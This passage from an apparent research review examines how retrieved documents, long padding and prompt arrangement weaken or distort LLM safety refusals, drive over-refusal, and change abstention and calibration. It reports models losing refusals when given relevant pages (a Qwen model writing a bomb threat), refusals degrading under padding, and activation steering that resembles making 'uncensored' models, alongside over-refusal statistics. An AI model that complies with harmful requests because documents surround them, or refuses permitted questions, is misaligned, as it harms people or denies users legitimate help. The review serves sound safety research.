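The gap between chat and agent was also smaller in larger models. Yu and colleagues ran the Wikipedia agent on Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The gap narrowed from 31 points in the smallest model to 6 in the largest on XSTest, and from 58 to 21 on SafeArena, though they stress that it never closed.

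They also argue that the loss of safety is largely independent of what the agent retrieves. Their evidence is that a single page produced most of the effect, and that better search queries, which roughly tripled the share of relevant pages found, did not restore refusals. These results show that the number and quality of the pages made little difference, but no agent received pages on an unrelated topic, so they don't show whether the subject of the pages mattered.

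Agent frameworks also add instructions about when to search, how to use the results and what a finished answer looks like. Yu and colleagues did not test these instructions without retrieved text, so their results cannot separate the effect of the documents from that of the framework. Searching by choice may be safer than receiving documents automatically. *SafeSearch* (2025) reports that a plain RAG system typically gave more harmful answers than an agent that could decline to search. Even so, the safest model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.9% to 11.2% when it was used as a search agent, and training for usefulness alone made the agents less safe.

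### Whether the subject of the documents matters

All of these models are old by now, and no one appears to have published a repeat of An and colleagues' comparison on the leading commercial models of 2026. One obstacle is that sending a provider hundreds of harmful questions can breach its terms of service, so Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested only open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. Their study is the closest to a replication, and it separates kinds of document that An and colleagues had mixed together.

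The study used 346 harmful questions written from Wikipedia articles with the help of a Claude model. Each model answered every question under four conditions: without documents, with the article that contained the answer, with articles on the same topic that did not contain it, and with random articles on subjects such as birds and gardens. An answer counted as unsafe if at least two of three judge models flagged it.

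All five models gave unsafe answers most often when the article contained the answer. When the article was on topic but did not contain the answer, Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Ministral gave unsafe answers no more often than in chat, Phi-4 did so slightly more often, and only Qwen-2.5 did so clearly more often. In one case, Qwen refused a question in chat, but when given documents it noted that they lacked the information and then supplied it from memory. Random articles produced the fewest unsafe answers in every model.

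This effect is much weaker than the one An and colleagues found, and the choice of questions may explain part of the difference. A question written from one article often asks for a specific fact, which a small model may not know. Without documents, the five models gave the expected answer to between 6% and 26% of the questions. An and colleagues' questions included broad requests for guides and speeches, which a model can easily write from memory.

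The low rates with random articles are also less reassuring than they look. The models were instructed to use only the documents, and they often declined because the documents contained nothing relevant. Phi-4 refused one question in chat because the topic was harmful, but when given articles about gardening, it said it had no information on the subject. This abstention does not show what the model would do if it had the information, as Indira Saravanan and Fraser themselves note.

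In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) used broader requests and real web pages. They gave eight open models 320 harmful requests, with the same safety prompt in every condition. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1, a safe refusal, to 5, full compliance. The average score was 1.80 without a page, 2.47 with a relevant page pasted into the prompt, and 2.66 when the model fetched the same page with a tool. The share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% with the tool.

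Some of those pages explained how to do the harmful thing, so the averages overstate the effect of harmless documents. Pages that argued against it are the better test, and they still raised the score to 2.25. In one case, a page about evacuating a building and reporting incidents led a Qwen model to write a bomb threat it had refused to write without the page. The harmful details in such answers were often missing from the page, and masking topic-specific words brought the refusals back. When the models fetched pages on unrelated subjects, the average score was 1.72, slightly below the score without any page.

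The same researchers tried the opposing pages on six commercial models. Claude Sonnet, o4-mini and GPT-4 moved by less than 0.1 points, DeepSeek-V3 by 0.22, and two Gemini Flash models by 0.39 and 0.61. As in An and colleagues' test, models that refuse reliably in chat can differ a good deal when given documents, and some barely change.

### Three explanations

An and colleagues' main explanation is the task mismatch on which the chat-bound view rests. On its own, this explanation fits poorly with the results for unrelated pages. The models in Nawal and colleagues' test still had to fetch a page and answer from its content, so the task was the same, but the harm disappeared when the page was unrelated. The explanation may still hold, because an unrelated page gives a model an easy reason to abstain, and abstaining could hide a weakened tendency to refuse.

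An and colleagues also suggested that a relevant document may make the topic seem unproblematic, which shifts the model from caution towards helpfulness. This is consistent with the importance of relevance and with the harmful details that came from memory. The average score also fell from 2.66 to 2.44 when the models fetched the page for an innocent request and received the harmful request only in the next turn. Nawal and colleagues take this to mean that a model is less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has started acting on it. But nobody has shown that the models judge the topic to be safe. Words on a topic may simply make related knowledge easier to produce, however the model judges the request.

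The remaining explanation is that following the context competes with safety. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, placed examples of bad answers in a narrow domain in the prompt and then asked harmless, unrelated questions. With 16 examples, models from four families gave misaligned answers between 1% and 24% of the time. Telling the models to put safety first reduced the rate, and telling them to put the context first increased it. A typical RAG prompt also tells the model to follow the context, so it could shift the balance away from safety.

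Applying this to retrieval takes some care, because examples show the model how to behave, while documents only give it something to read. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same harmful answers either as examples or as documents. The rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions was 30 to 32 points higher with examples than with documents, where it stayed below 1%. Documents did raise the rate when the prompt asked the model to continue in their style, in one test from 0% to 68%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between examples and documents.

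So documents seem to interfere with a model's safe behaviour mainly when it is instructed to treat them as examples to follow. An ordinary RAG prompt only instructs the model to answer from the documents. Both experiments also paired harmful text with innocent questions, the reverse of An and colleagues' design, so they are evidence about the effect of harmless paragraphs only by analogy.

Liu and colleagues found that a system message, a standing instruction from the developer, could cancel the request to continue in the documents' style by labelling the text as untrusted evidence. Misaligned answers fell from 40–56% to zero. If the same competition explained the loss of refusals in Yu and colleagues' agents, their safety prompts might have restored more than half of the lost refusals. The comparison is loose, because most of those agents ran on small models that follow instructions less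 reliably than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Present evidence suggests that harmless documents weaken refusal mainly through their relevance to the request. A document on the subject makes the model more likely to answer, though much of the harmful content comes from the model's memory, and the instructions can strengthen or weaken the effect. The evidence against a mismatch of tasks as the sole explanation is weaker than it looks, because it comes from conditions that gave the models an easy reason to abstain.

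### An experiment to separate them

A better experiment would use harmful requests that a model can demonstrably fulfil from memory, which researchers could check with an uncensored copy. Every prompt would allow the model to use its own knowledge. The documents would be either harmless paragraphs on the topic or unrelated paragraphs of the same length, with a condition without documents for comparison. Half of the prompts with documents would ask the model to combine them with what it knows, and the other half would ask only for an answer to the question. Each version would appear with and without an instruction to put safety before following the documents, and judges would label refusals, abstentions and harmful answers separately.

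If asking the model to combine sources lowers refusals, they should fall whenever the prompt makes that request, even when the paragraphs are on an unrelated subject such as birds. They should not fall when relevant paragraphs are present but the prompt does not ask the model to use them. If relevant text makes the model favour helpfulness, relevant paragraphs should lower refusals whether or not the prompt asks the model to use them, and unrelated paragraphs should have no such effect. If following the context competes with safety, refusals should fall most when the prompt tells the model to use relevant paragraphs, and the instruction to put safety first should restore far more refusals in that condition than it adds when there are no documents.

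## Whether length and arrangement change refusal, and in which direction

Retrieval lengthens a prompt and changes its content. Five paragraphs of Wikipedia add at least a thousand tokens, and a search agent can gather tens of thousands. An and colleagues found that more paragraphs made unsafe answers more likely, but every paragraph they added was also relevant to the question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser reasoned that if length alone were responsible, random articles would lead to as many unsafe answers as relevant articles. In their test, random articles led to the fewest unsafe answers, although many of the answers given with random articles were abstentions. Other researchers have varied length more directly by padding the prompt with text unrelated to the request.

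### Padding an agent's task

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) used tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives an agent simulated tools and harmful instructions, such as posting a fabricated video of two politicians as real. They used harmless tasks for comparison. To keep the tasks easy, they gave the agent step-by-step instructions and named the first tool to call. They added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task. The padding was random tokens, fiction, text on the task's general subject, or descriptions of other tasks that the agent was told to ignore.

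The table shows what happened as they added random tokens after the task.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rise from about 5% to about 40% | Falls from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fall from about 80% to either 10% or 40% | Falls to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dip slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jump near the model's limit | Falls by 10 points |
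| GPT-5 | Stay very high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, with no results beyond that |

The paper is inconsistent about Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate with 200,000 tokens of padding. The abstract gives about 10%, while the results section gives half the original 80%, or about 40%. The rate fell by about 70 points according to the abstract and about 40 according to the results section.

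Neither the fall in Grok's refusal rate nor the rise in GPT-4.1-nano's is good evidence about safety, because both models were losing the ability to do the tasks. At 200,000 tokens Grok could not complete even harmless tasks, so it refused less without doing more harm. GPT-4.1-nano got worse at harmless tasks as its refusals rose. At 800,000 tokens it performed even worse, yet it refused less often than at 200,000, which is hard to explain as growing caution.

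A confused model can also appear to refuse a question it could have answered, for reasons unrelated to harm. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between the facts of a problem and the question. In one case, the facts were that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 blank spaces, the model restated these facts correctly but concluded that it could not determine x3.

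A judge that checks an agent's transcript for refusals could easily count a similar statement as a refusal. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. They used GPT-4.1-nano to judge refusals for every model except GPT-5, and they could not rule out that the companies serving the models applied their own filters. GPT-5's steady refusal rate is the study's clearest sign that refusal can persist despite a great deal of padding, though they did not check how well GPT-5 performed harmless tasks at those lengths.

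Some agents refused only after calling a tool, and for Grok the share of these late refusals grew with the padding. An agent that searches for harmful information and then declines to post it has already done part of the task. Safe behaviour early in a run may also not last. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of long runs with tools, reports on 16 runs that ended in unsafe behaviour. None became unsafe in the first four turns, and it took until turn 11 for half of them to do so. However, the benchmark includes several methods of attack, so length is not the only possible cause.

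GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast kept more of their ability on harmful tasks when the padding came before the task than when it came after. The table shows results with the padding after the task, but a typical RAG prompt puts the documents before the question. The table may therefore overstate the effect of retrieved text of the same length.

### Long documents on the subject

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) paired 1,543 instructions designed to elicit unsafe answers with real web documents on the same subject, which averaged 5,424 words. All 16 models tested were less safe with the documents than without them. The share of cases with safe answers fell from 74.2% to 13.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 73.7% to 40.4% for GPT-4o, and from 89.9% to 77.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

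Part of this fall comes from the scoring. With documents, each model answered twice, once with the instruction before the documents and once with it after, and a case counted as safe only if both answers were safe. Even if the documents did not change the rate of unsafe answers in either position, the share of unsafe cases could double, because the two positions might produce unsafe answers in different cases. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, doubling would raise the unsafe share from 10.1% to 20.2%, close to the observed 22.3%, so the scoring could account for nearly all of the change. It cannot do so for Llama-3.1-8B, whose unsafe share rose from 25.8% to 86.6%, well above the 51.6% that doubling would produce.

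Some of the instructions also asked the model to summarise or rewrite the documents. Without documents, a model may have given a safe answer to such an instruction only because it had nothing to summarise or rewrite.

The reweighting view predicts that models keep their order, and the results are mixed. Among the eight commercial models, the rank correlation between safety with and without documents was about 0.9. Among the eight open models it was only about 0.1, so an open model's rank on the short prompts was almost no guide to its rank with documents. Llama-3.1-8B was the second safest open model without documents and the second least safe with them, while two larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, moved to the top.

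Lu and colleagues ran two further tests on four of the models to separate content from length. In the first, which varied content at a constant length, relevant documents produced the lowest safety rates in all four models, while random words and documents on other subjects had similar effects to each other. In the second, they kept only the most relevant paragraphs of long documents, up to a set length. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and then barely changed, while the two Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the text grew. But the longer versions also contained more paragraphs about the harmful subject, so the Llama result does not show the effect of length alone.

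One proposed mechanism is dilution, in which the harmful part of a prompt becomes a smaller share of the whole as the text grows. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, mixed hateful, offensive or toxic sentences with ordinary ones and asked three small open models to list the harmful ones. As the prompt grew from 600 to 6,000 tokens, the models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences. They were generally best at finding those near the beginning. This is indirect evidence about refusal, since the models were asked to find harmful sentences rather than decide whether to fulfil a request.

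Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*. They gave 11 models harmful requests about images, with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in and reading text. The rate of failing to refuse was higher with tools for every model, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. It rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

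Failures became more common as the number of tool calls rose, which would fit dilution. But the models decided how many calls to make, and a model that immediately recognises a harmful request may refuse without calling any tools. The correlation could therefore arise even if the calls had no effect.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Takehi and colleagues repeated the original request and image just before the model gave its final answer, and failures fell by 7.6% on average. This suggests the request had lost some of its influence by the end of the run, although repeating a request also draws attention to it. They also tried a fake zoom tool that returned the original image unchanged. Failures stayed at about 34%, the same as with the real tool, so the details the tool revealed were not the main cause. This is consistent with relevance being important in text retrieval, because the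 unchanged image was still on the subject of the request.

### Harmful passages beside harmless questions

The arrangement of documents can also make a model refuse too much. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built RAGREFUSE, a benchmark of 2,970 prompts. Each combines a harmless or harmful question with three, five or seven passages. The passages follow 15 arrangements, from all harmless to all harmful, with mixed sets in several orders. In one example, a question about how to evaluate chest pain comes with two passages of ordinary clinical advice and a third that offers a fake medical certificate.

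Llama-3.1-8B declined 53.4% of the harmless questions. It seldom did so when all the passages were harmless, but refusals rose steeply with the number of harmful passages. Placing one harmful passage between two harmless ones roughly doubled the rate. Extending the same pattern from three passages to seven increased refusals by about 20 to 25%, but it also added harmful text, so this does not show that length caused the increase. Refusals also varied by subject, with chemistry questions drawing the most.

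Qwen1.5-7B declined only 4.7%, so the same passages had very different effects on two models of similar size. Maskey and colleagues attribute Qwen's result to its reasoning before it answers, which is an odd explanation for a model that predates the first widely used reasoning models.

Some of Llama's refusals may have been abstentions, because the prompt told the model to use only the passages, and a set of entirely harmful passages would often lack the answer to a harmless question. The result still complements An and colleagues' finding that Llama-3-8B answered far more harmful questions when the documents contained harmful answers. If both findings hold for the same model, harmful text makes it more likely to answer harmful requests and less likely to answer harmless ones. An overall refusal rate could not show this pattern.

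Maskey and colleagues also tried to correct the over-refusals without retraining. They recorded the model's internal activations on harmless questions that it answered and on harmless questions that it declined because of contaminated passages. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction *v*, which they added to the activations *h* at one layer as the model wrote each token:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{answered}} - \bar{h}_{\text{declined}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

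The number α sets the strength of the push. Over-refusals fell from 53.4% to 4.3% in Llama and from 4.7% to zero in Qwen. Maskey and colleagues conclude that the method preserves legitimate refusals, but their results table covers only harmless questions. They also chose the layer and α that maximised direct answers to harmless questions on part of the test set. A change that removed refusal altogether would have scored just as well, and other developers have made "uncensored" models with a similar edit. The method needs a test on harmful questions before anyone relies on it.

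### Harmful aims that a model must infer

A chat request usually states what the user wants, but in a long input, a harmful aim may become clear only when a model combines information from several places. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models on the same harmful aims, both stated directly and left to be inferred, and varied the amount of unrelated text around them. The table gives the average percentage of safe responses.

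| Harmful aim | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 100 | 96 | 95 |
| Inferred | 55 | 43 | 42 |

The first row is one of the better tests of length because the request is the same at every length. Much of the small drop comes from one model, Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 100% to 55%. Without it, the average at 64,000 tokens would be about 97%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%. However, the measure is lenient. A response counted as unsafe only if the judge gave it the highest of five scores for fulfilling the harmful aim, so a muddled attempt to help would count as safe.

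Having to infer the aim mattered far more than length, even when no text was added. Poor comprehension does not seem to explain the unsafe responses, because GPT-oss-20b worked out harmless aims of the same kind at least 95% of the time with 64,000 tokens, but gave safe responses to only 40 to 53% of the harmful ones. More reasoning helped at that length, raising GPT-oss-120b's rate of safe responses from 12% at its lowest reasoning setting to 63% at its highest.

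Fu and colleagues also tested SafePATH and STAR-1, two versions of the small reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B that other researchers had trained further for safety. Both handled every case safely when the aim was explicit. When they had to infer the aim, SafePATH responded safely in 82.3% of cases and STAR-1 in 55.0%, compared with 34.2% for the original model. The safety training therefore carried over, but incompletely. It also sharply increased over-refusal on XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain no long documents, from 1.6% to 41.2% for SafePATH and 36.4% for STAR-1.

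This supports part of the chat-bound view. Training can teach a model to refuse every explicitly harmful request and still leave it much less reliable when the harm is implicit. But this difficulty appears at any length, and most questions to a RAG system state what the user wants, so the low figures for inferred aims are not failure rates for retrieval in general.

### Rules that come with the prompt

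Developers often add their own rules to the prompt, and models may follow these less reliably over a long session. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, compared rules that require something with rules that forbid it. An agent investigated a fictional computer fault and, in its second turn, read a file with eight rules. Three required it to include certain text in every response, such as an incident number, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. The agent later wrote a report on the fault, which Gamage checked automatically against all eight rules.

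Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the required incident number every time. Gamage concludes that models stop following prohibitions as a conversation goes on but keep following requirements, and warns that they could also stop following rules such as never disclosing passwords.

The evidence for such a broad conclusion is thin. Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, to 53% at turn 25, but its compliance with the other three prohibitions never dropped below 87%. Google's Gemma 4 followed nearly all the rules at every depth, so the decline depends on the model as much as on the kind of rule.

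The cause is also uncertain. A model that has included the incident number in every response can copy it from its own earlier text, but a model that has obeyed a ban has nothing to copy. Once a model has used bullet points, it can copy those too. Gamage tested the effect of length by adding either 20 descriptions of irrelevant cloud-computing tools or 20 neutral descriptions at least as long. In the two models that received both, the content of the cloud descriptions accounted for 62% and 100% of the added failures. Neither model was among the four with results for each rule, so the result does not explain Mistral's decline.

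Most importantly, these rules are instructions for a single session, and preference tuning did not teach the models to follow them. Models tend to use bullet points by default, so Mistral's decline looks more like a return to that default than a loss of trained behavior. It is weak evidence about whether a model will keep refusing harmful requests, but it is a reason not to rely on a safety instruction given only once, at the start of a long session.

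### Isolating the effect of length

Length alone has no consistent effect on refusal. With up to about 64,000 tokens of unrelated text, most of the models that Fu and colleagues tested still handled explicit harmful requests safely, though Gemini 3 Flash was a clear exception. With more unrelated text, refusals rose in one of Hadeliya and colleagues' models and fell in another, but both were failing at harmless tasks by then. Relevant text has a more consistent effect, usually making models less safe.

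A cleaner test could borrow a method from Du and colleagues, who in their strictest condition masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. Only the distance between the facts and the question changed, and performance still dropped. Researchers could place masked filler between a harmful request that the model can fulfil from memory and the start of the model's answer. Masking requires access to a model's internals, so tests of commercial models would have to use blank spaces or unrelated prose instead.

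Each harmful request would need a harmless counterpart of similar difficulty. For a prompt with *L* tokens of filler, the useful quantity is the difference between the two refusal rates:

$$S(L) = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmful}, L) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless}, L)$$

Suppose that refusals of harmful requests rise from 5% to 40% as the filler grows, while refusals of harmless ones rise from 0% to 35%. *S* stays at 5 points, so the model has become less useful without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If *S* fell while the model still answered the harmless requests correctly, length itself would be weakening refusal. If *S* fell only when the model also got the harmless requests wrong, a general loss of competence would be the more likely cause.

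## Whether models still hedge and admit ignorance when documents are present

Hedging and abstention, unlike refusal, should vary with the evidence in the prompt. Two studies seem to disagree about how documents affect abstention. In one, models given documents answered questions they would otherwise have declined, and their answers were often wrong, while in the other they declined questions they could have answered.

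### Documents that reduce abstention

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google, sorts questions by whether the supplied documents are enough to answer them. A context counts as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, even a false one. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question that asks which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error code its name. A passage that names CERN is sufficient, while one that only explains what a 404 error is would be highly relevant but insufficient.

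Gemini 1.5 Pro did the sorting and agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. With documents, the share of questions Gemini declined to answer fell from 100% to 18.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suspect that any context makes a model more confident, so it answers wrongly where it would otherwise have abstained.

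The largest of these falls was mostly warranted. Gemini's 100% abstention rate without documents comes from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers can change over time, so the model had good reason to decline. The documents were sufficient for 77.4% of these questions, and with them Gemini answered about 78% of the whole set correctly. A smaller test on Mistral 7B, in which the prompt invited the model to reply "I don't know" both with and without documents, suggests the same. On Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts, adding documents reduced abstentions from 29.8% to 11.8%. Correct answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8%, and wrong answers fell slightly, from 63.6% to 59.4%.

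Gemma, a smaller Google model, provides better evidence of harm. Rashtchian and Juan report that it answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient documents. The first figure covers all the questions and the second only those with insufficient documents, but this difference cannot explain the whole rise. At least 22.6% of the questions in each set came with insufficient documents, so even if all of Gemma's wrong answers without documents had been to those questions, its error rate on them would have been at most 45%.

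### Passages that increase it

In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues first tested which questions each model could answer without documents, asking each question 16 times. They then added ten passages. In one condition none of the passages contained the answer, and in another only one did. Most results are for models with about 7 billion parameters. Qwen answered questions in Chinese and Llama in English.

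Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B declined none of the questions it could answer. It answered 78% correctly and 22% wrongly, because a model may not give the same answer every time. With ten unhelpful passages, it declined 36%, answered 50% wrongly and answered 14% correctly. When one of the ten passages contained the answer, it answered 99% correctly and declined none.

Zhou and colleagues emphasise the over-refusals, in which the passages led the model to decline some questions it knew the answers to. But the same passages also more than doubled its wrong answers, so the experiment reproduces the effect that Joren and colleagues describe.

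Their figures also show that, without documents, Qwen declined only about 5% of the questions it did not know but none of those it knew, so its rare admissions of ignorance were reliable. With ten unhelpful passages, it declined about 37% of the questions it did not know and 36% of those it knew, so declining had almost nothing to do with whether it knew the answer.

### Confidence and the Brier score

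A model that answers can still be more or less sure, and Zhou and colleagues measured how well that confidence matched its accuracy. They used the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p_i* is the model's confidence in answer *i*, from 0 to 1, and *o_i* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum if right and 0.81 if wrong. Lower scores are better, and a model that is always 50% confident scores 0.25 however often it is right.

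The researchers estimated confidence in several ways, including measuring agreement (the share of 16 answers that matched the most common one) and asking the model to state its confidence as a number. The table gives the scores for agreement and for the simplest of four prompts that asked for a number.

| Measure of confidence | No passages | Ten without the answer | One with the answer, nine without |
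|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Llama in English | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 |
| Agreement, Qwen in Chinese | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 |
| Stated, Llama in English | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Stated, Qwen in Chinese | 0.477 | 0.441 | 0.119 |

Adding one useful passage improved every score in the table. Much of this improvement comes from accuracy, because a model that is right 97% of the time and always 97% confident scores about 0.03.

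The effect of ten unhelpful passages on calibration depends on how confidence is measured. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such passages severely harm calibration, which is true in English when confidence is measured by agreement across 16 answers. But the calibration scores for stated confidence improved in both languages with all four prompts. Hedging is more like stated confidence than agreement, so the results do not show that unhelpful passages make a model worse at expressing doubt. The scores also exclude questions the model declined, so each column covers a somewhat different set of answers.

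### Relevance, instructions and size

Zhou and colleagues chose unhelpful passages that a search engine had ranked highly for the question. They call these passages irrelevant, but the passages were on or near the topic and lacked the answer, much like the page about 404 errors. Relevance therefore does not explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Unrelated text might have a different effect.

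The effect of documents on abstention depends more on whether the passages contain the answer and how often the model abstained without them. Joren and colleagues' overall rates combine questions with sufficient and insufficient documents, and a sufficient document removes the reason to decline. Their large models also abstained often without documents, whereas Zhou and colleagues' Qwen declined only 2.7% of all questions, so its rate had little room to fall. *Sufficient Context* shows the same pattern on HotpotQA, where Mistral declined only 7.6% of questions without documents and the rate rose slightly, to 9.2%, with them.

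Instructions can greatly affect how often models decline to answer. *Sufficient Context* prompted models to answer using only the search results and to finish with "The answer is:", without mentioning declining. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) instead required every response to begin with a choice between "answer" and "abstain". Given five passages that lacked the answer, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on at least 99% of questions, even when the prompt gave no advice about when to abstain. Zhou and colleagues found that the same model declined 36%. The questions and languages differed, and Setiawan used a compressed version of the model, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

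The instructions also determine whether declining is a mistake. A model told to use only the documents should decline a question that the documents do not answer, even if it could answer correctly from its training. If the developer allows it to use that knowledge, declining is an over-refusal.

Model size has no consistent effect on how often models decline to answer. Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash declined 73.1% of questions whose documents human labellers had judged insufficient, while the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 50%. But *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B declined more often than Qwen3-8B when given similarly unhelpful search results.

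The two findings are compatible because documents change how a model decides whether to answer. Without them it can rely only on its own knowledge, but once they are present the decision depends heavily on whether the passages appear to contain the answer. Cautious models then answer more, models that rarely declined may decline more, and both can make mistakes when the passages are unhelpful. This counts against the chat-bound prediction that expressions of doubt fade when documents are present. The updating view does better, but it does not predict that passages lacking the answer will make a model decline questions it can answer from its own knowledge.

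### Training a model to decline

Zhou and colleagues tried two ways to improve Qwen's abstentions. Refusal-aware tuning, or R-tuning, finds questions that the model gets wrong and trains it, with no passages in the prompt, to answer them with "I don't know". In-context fine-tuning adds passages to the training prompts. In one version all the passages were unhelpful, and the model learned to answer if it knew the answer and otherwise to say that it didn't know. In another, all the passages were helpful, and the model learned to always answer.

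The table shows the percentage of questions each version of Qwen declined to answer. The figures for unknown questions are derived from other rates in the paper.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Known questions, ten unhelpful passages | Unknown questions, ten unhelpful passages | Known questions, one helpful passage among ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 36 | 37 | 0 |
| R-tuning | 68 | 76 | 7 |
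| In-context, unhelpful passages | 27 | 58 | 17 |
| In-context, helpful passages | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R-tuning made over-refusal much worse and barely improved the model's ability to distinguish questions it could answer correctly from those it could not. The habit of saying "I don't know", which the model had learned on bare questions, carried over to prompts with passages, but as a general tendency to decline.

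Training with unhelpful passages worked better because it reduced needless abstentions and increased justified ones, although the model then declined 17% of the questions it knew even when a passage contained the answer. Training with helpful passages eliminated over-refusal, but only because the model stopped abstaining, so a developer who looked only at over-refusal would choose the worse model.

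Adding "I don't know" to the training data does not always make a model decline to answer more often. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on Musique questions with documents, replacing a fifth of the answers with "I don't know". The model's abstention rate fell from 11.8% to about 2% or less, perhaps because the other four-fifths of the examples trained it to answer.

### A passage that contains a false answer

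If abstention depends on whether the passages appear to contain an answer, models should abstain less often when given a false one. Setiawan tested this on three small models, Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 532 questions, an automatic procedure took a passage containing the right answer and replaced that answer with a false one of the same type. For instance, a passage about the singer Tami Lynn was changed to be about Anne Archer. The prompt contained the altered passage and four others that lacked the answer.

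The models were explicitly told to abstain if the context was insufficient. They answered at most 1% of the questions when all five passages lacked the answer, but 41.6% on average with the altered passage, with a range of 13.6% to 74.3% depending on the model and question set. They repeated the planted answer in 63% of these responses and gave the right one in only 3%. Asking them to reason step by step about whether the context was sufficient reduced the share of questions they answered only slightly, to 37.8%.

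By Joren and colleagues' definition, context can be sufficient even if the answer it supports is false, so the altered passages count as sufficient. An instruction to abstain when the context is insufficient therefore does not apply to them.

Setiawan sets a demanding standard by counting every answer in this condition as a failure. Without documents, the models answered only 12% of these questions correctly, so they usually lacked the information to detect the error. A person who looked up an unfamiliar singer in a reference work with the same mistake would repeat it too. On the updating view, a model that accepts an error from a normally reliable source has still updated correctly. The result shows how much doubt a fluent passage can remove, but in most cases it doesn't show that a model ignored information it had learned. About a third of the answers were neither correct nor copied from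 the altered passage, and these are harder to excuse.

Checking answers against the model's memory restored some caution but also blocked many correct answers. Setiawan asked each question again without passages and made the system abstain if the model confidently gave a different answer. This reduced the rate of answering with altered passages to 13.3%. But when all the passages were genuine and supportive, the system declined about half of the questions it had previously answered correctly. A less strict check used a second model to look for contradictions between the passages and the remembered answer. It let through about as many answers based on altered passages (14%) and discarded 31% of the correct ones. It failed when the model's memory and the altered passage contained the same wrong answer.

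### Search tools that say they found nothing

An ordinary search tool returns its best matches even when none contains the answer, so an agent must detect for itself that the search has failed. Chandradevan and colleagues tested what happens when the tool reports the failure.

The researchers used 557 questions and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, they removed the articles that contained the answer and checked that nothing else the agent saw revealed it. The search tool then returned a short message instead of poor matches, saying that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. In a separate condition, the tool worked normally, but the system prompt told the agent to answer "unknown" if it lacked supporting evidence.

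The table gives averages over two sets of questions, in per cent.

| Agent | Abstains, normal tool | Abstains, system prompt | Abstains, tool's message | Wrong, normal tool | Wrong, tool's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 19 | 94 | 82 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31 | 42 | 100 | 62 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 36 | 57 | 50 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 14 | 3 | 41 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 21 | 4 | 51 | 47 |
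| Search-R1 | 0 | not tested | 1 | 96 | 94 |

The Qwen3 models and Haiku 4.5 admitted ignorance much more often when they had no passages to draw on. With the normal tool, 65% of the agents' wrong answers copied words from an unhelpful passage. A warning that the results might be unreliable had little effect if the passages still followed it. Adding a sentence to the explanation that suggested a different query or the answer "unknown" made Haiku abstain much more often, raising its abstention rate from 34% to 70% on one set of questions.

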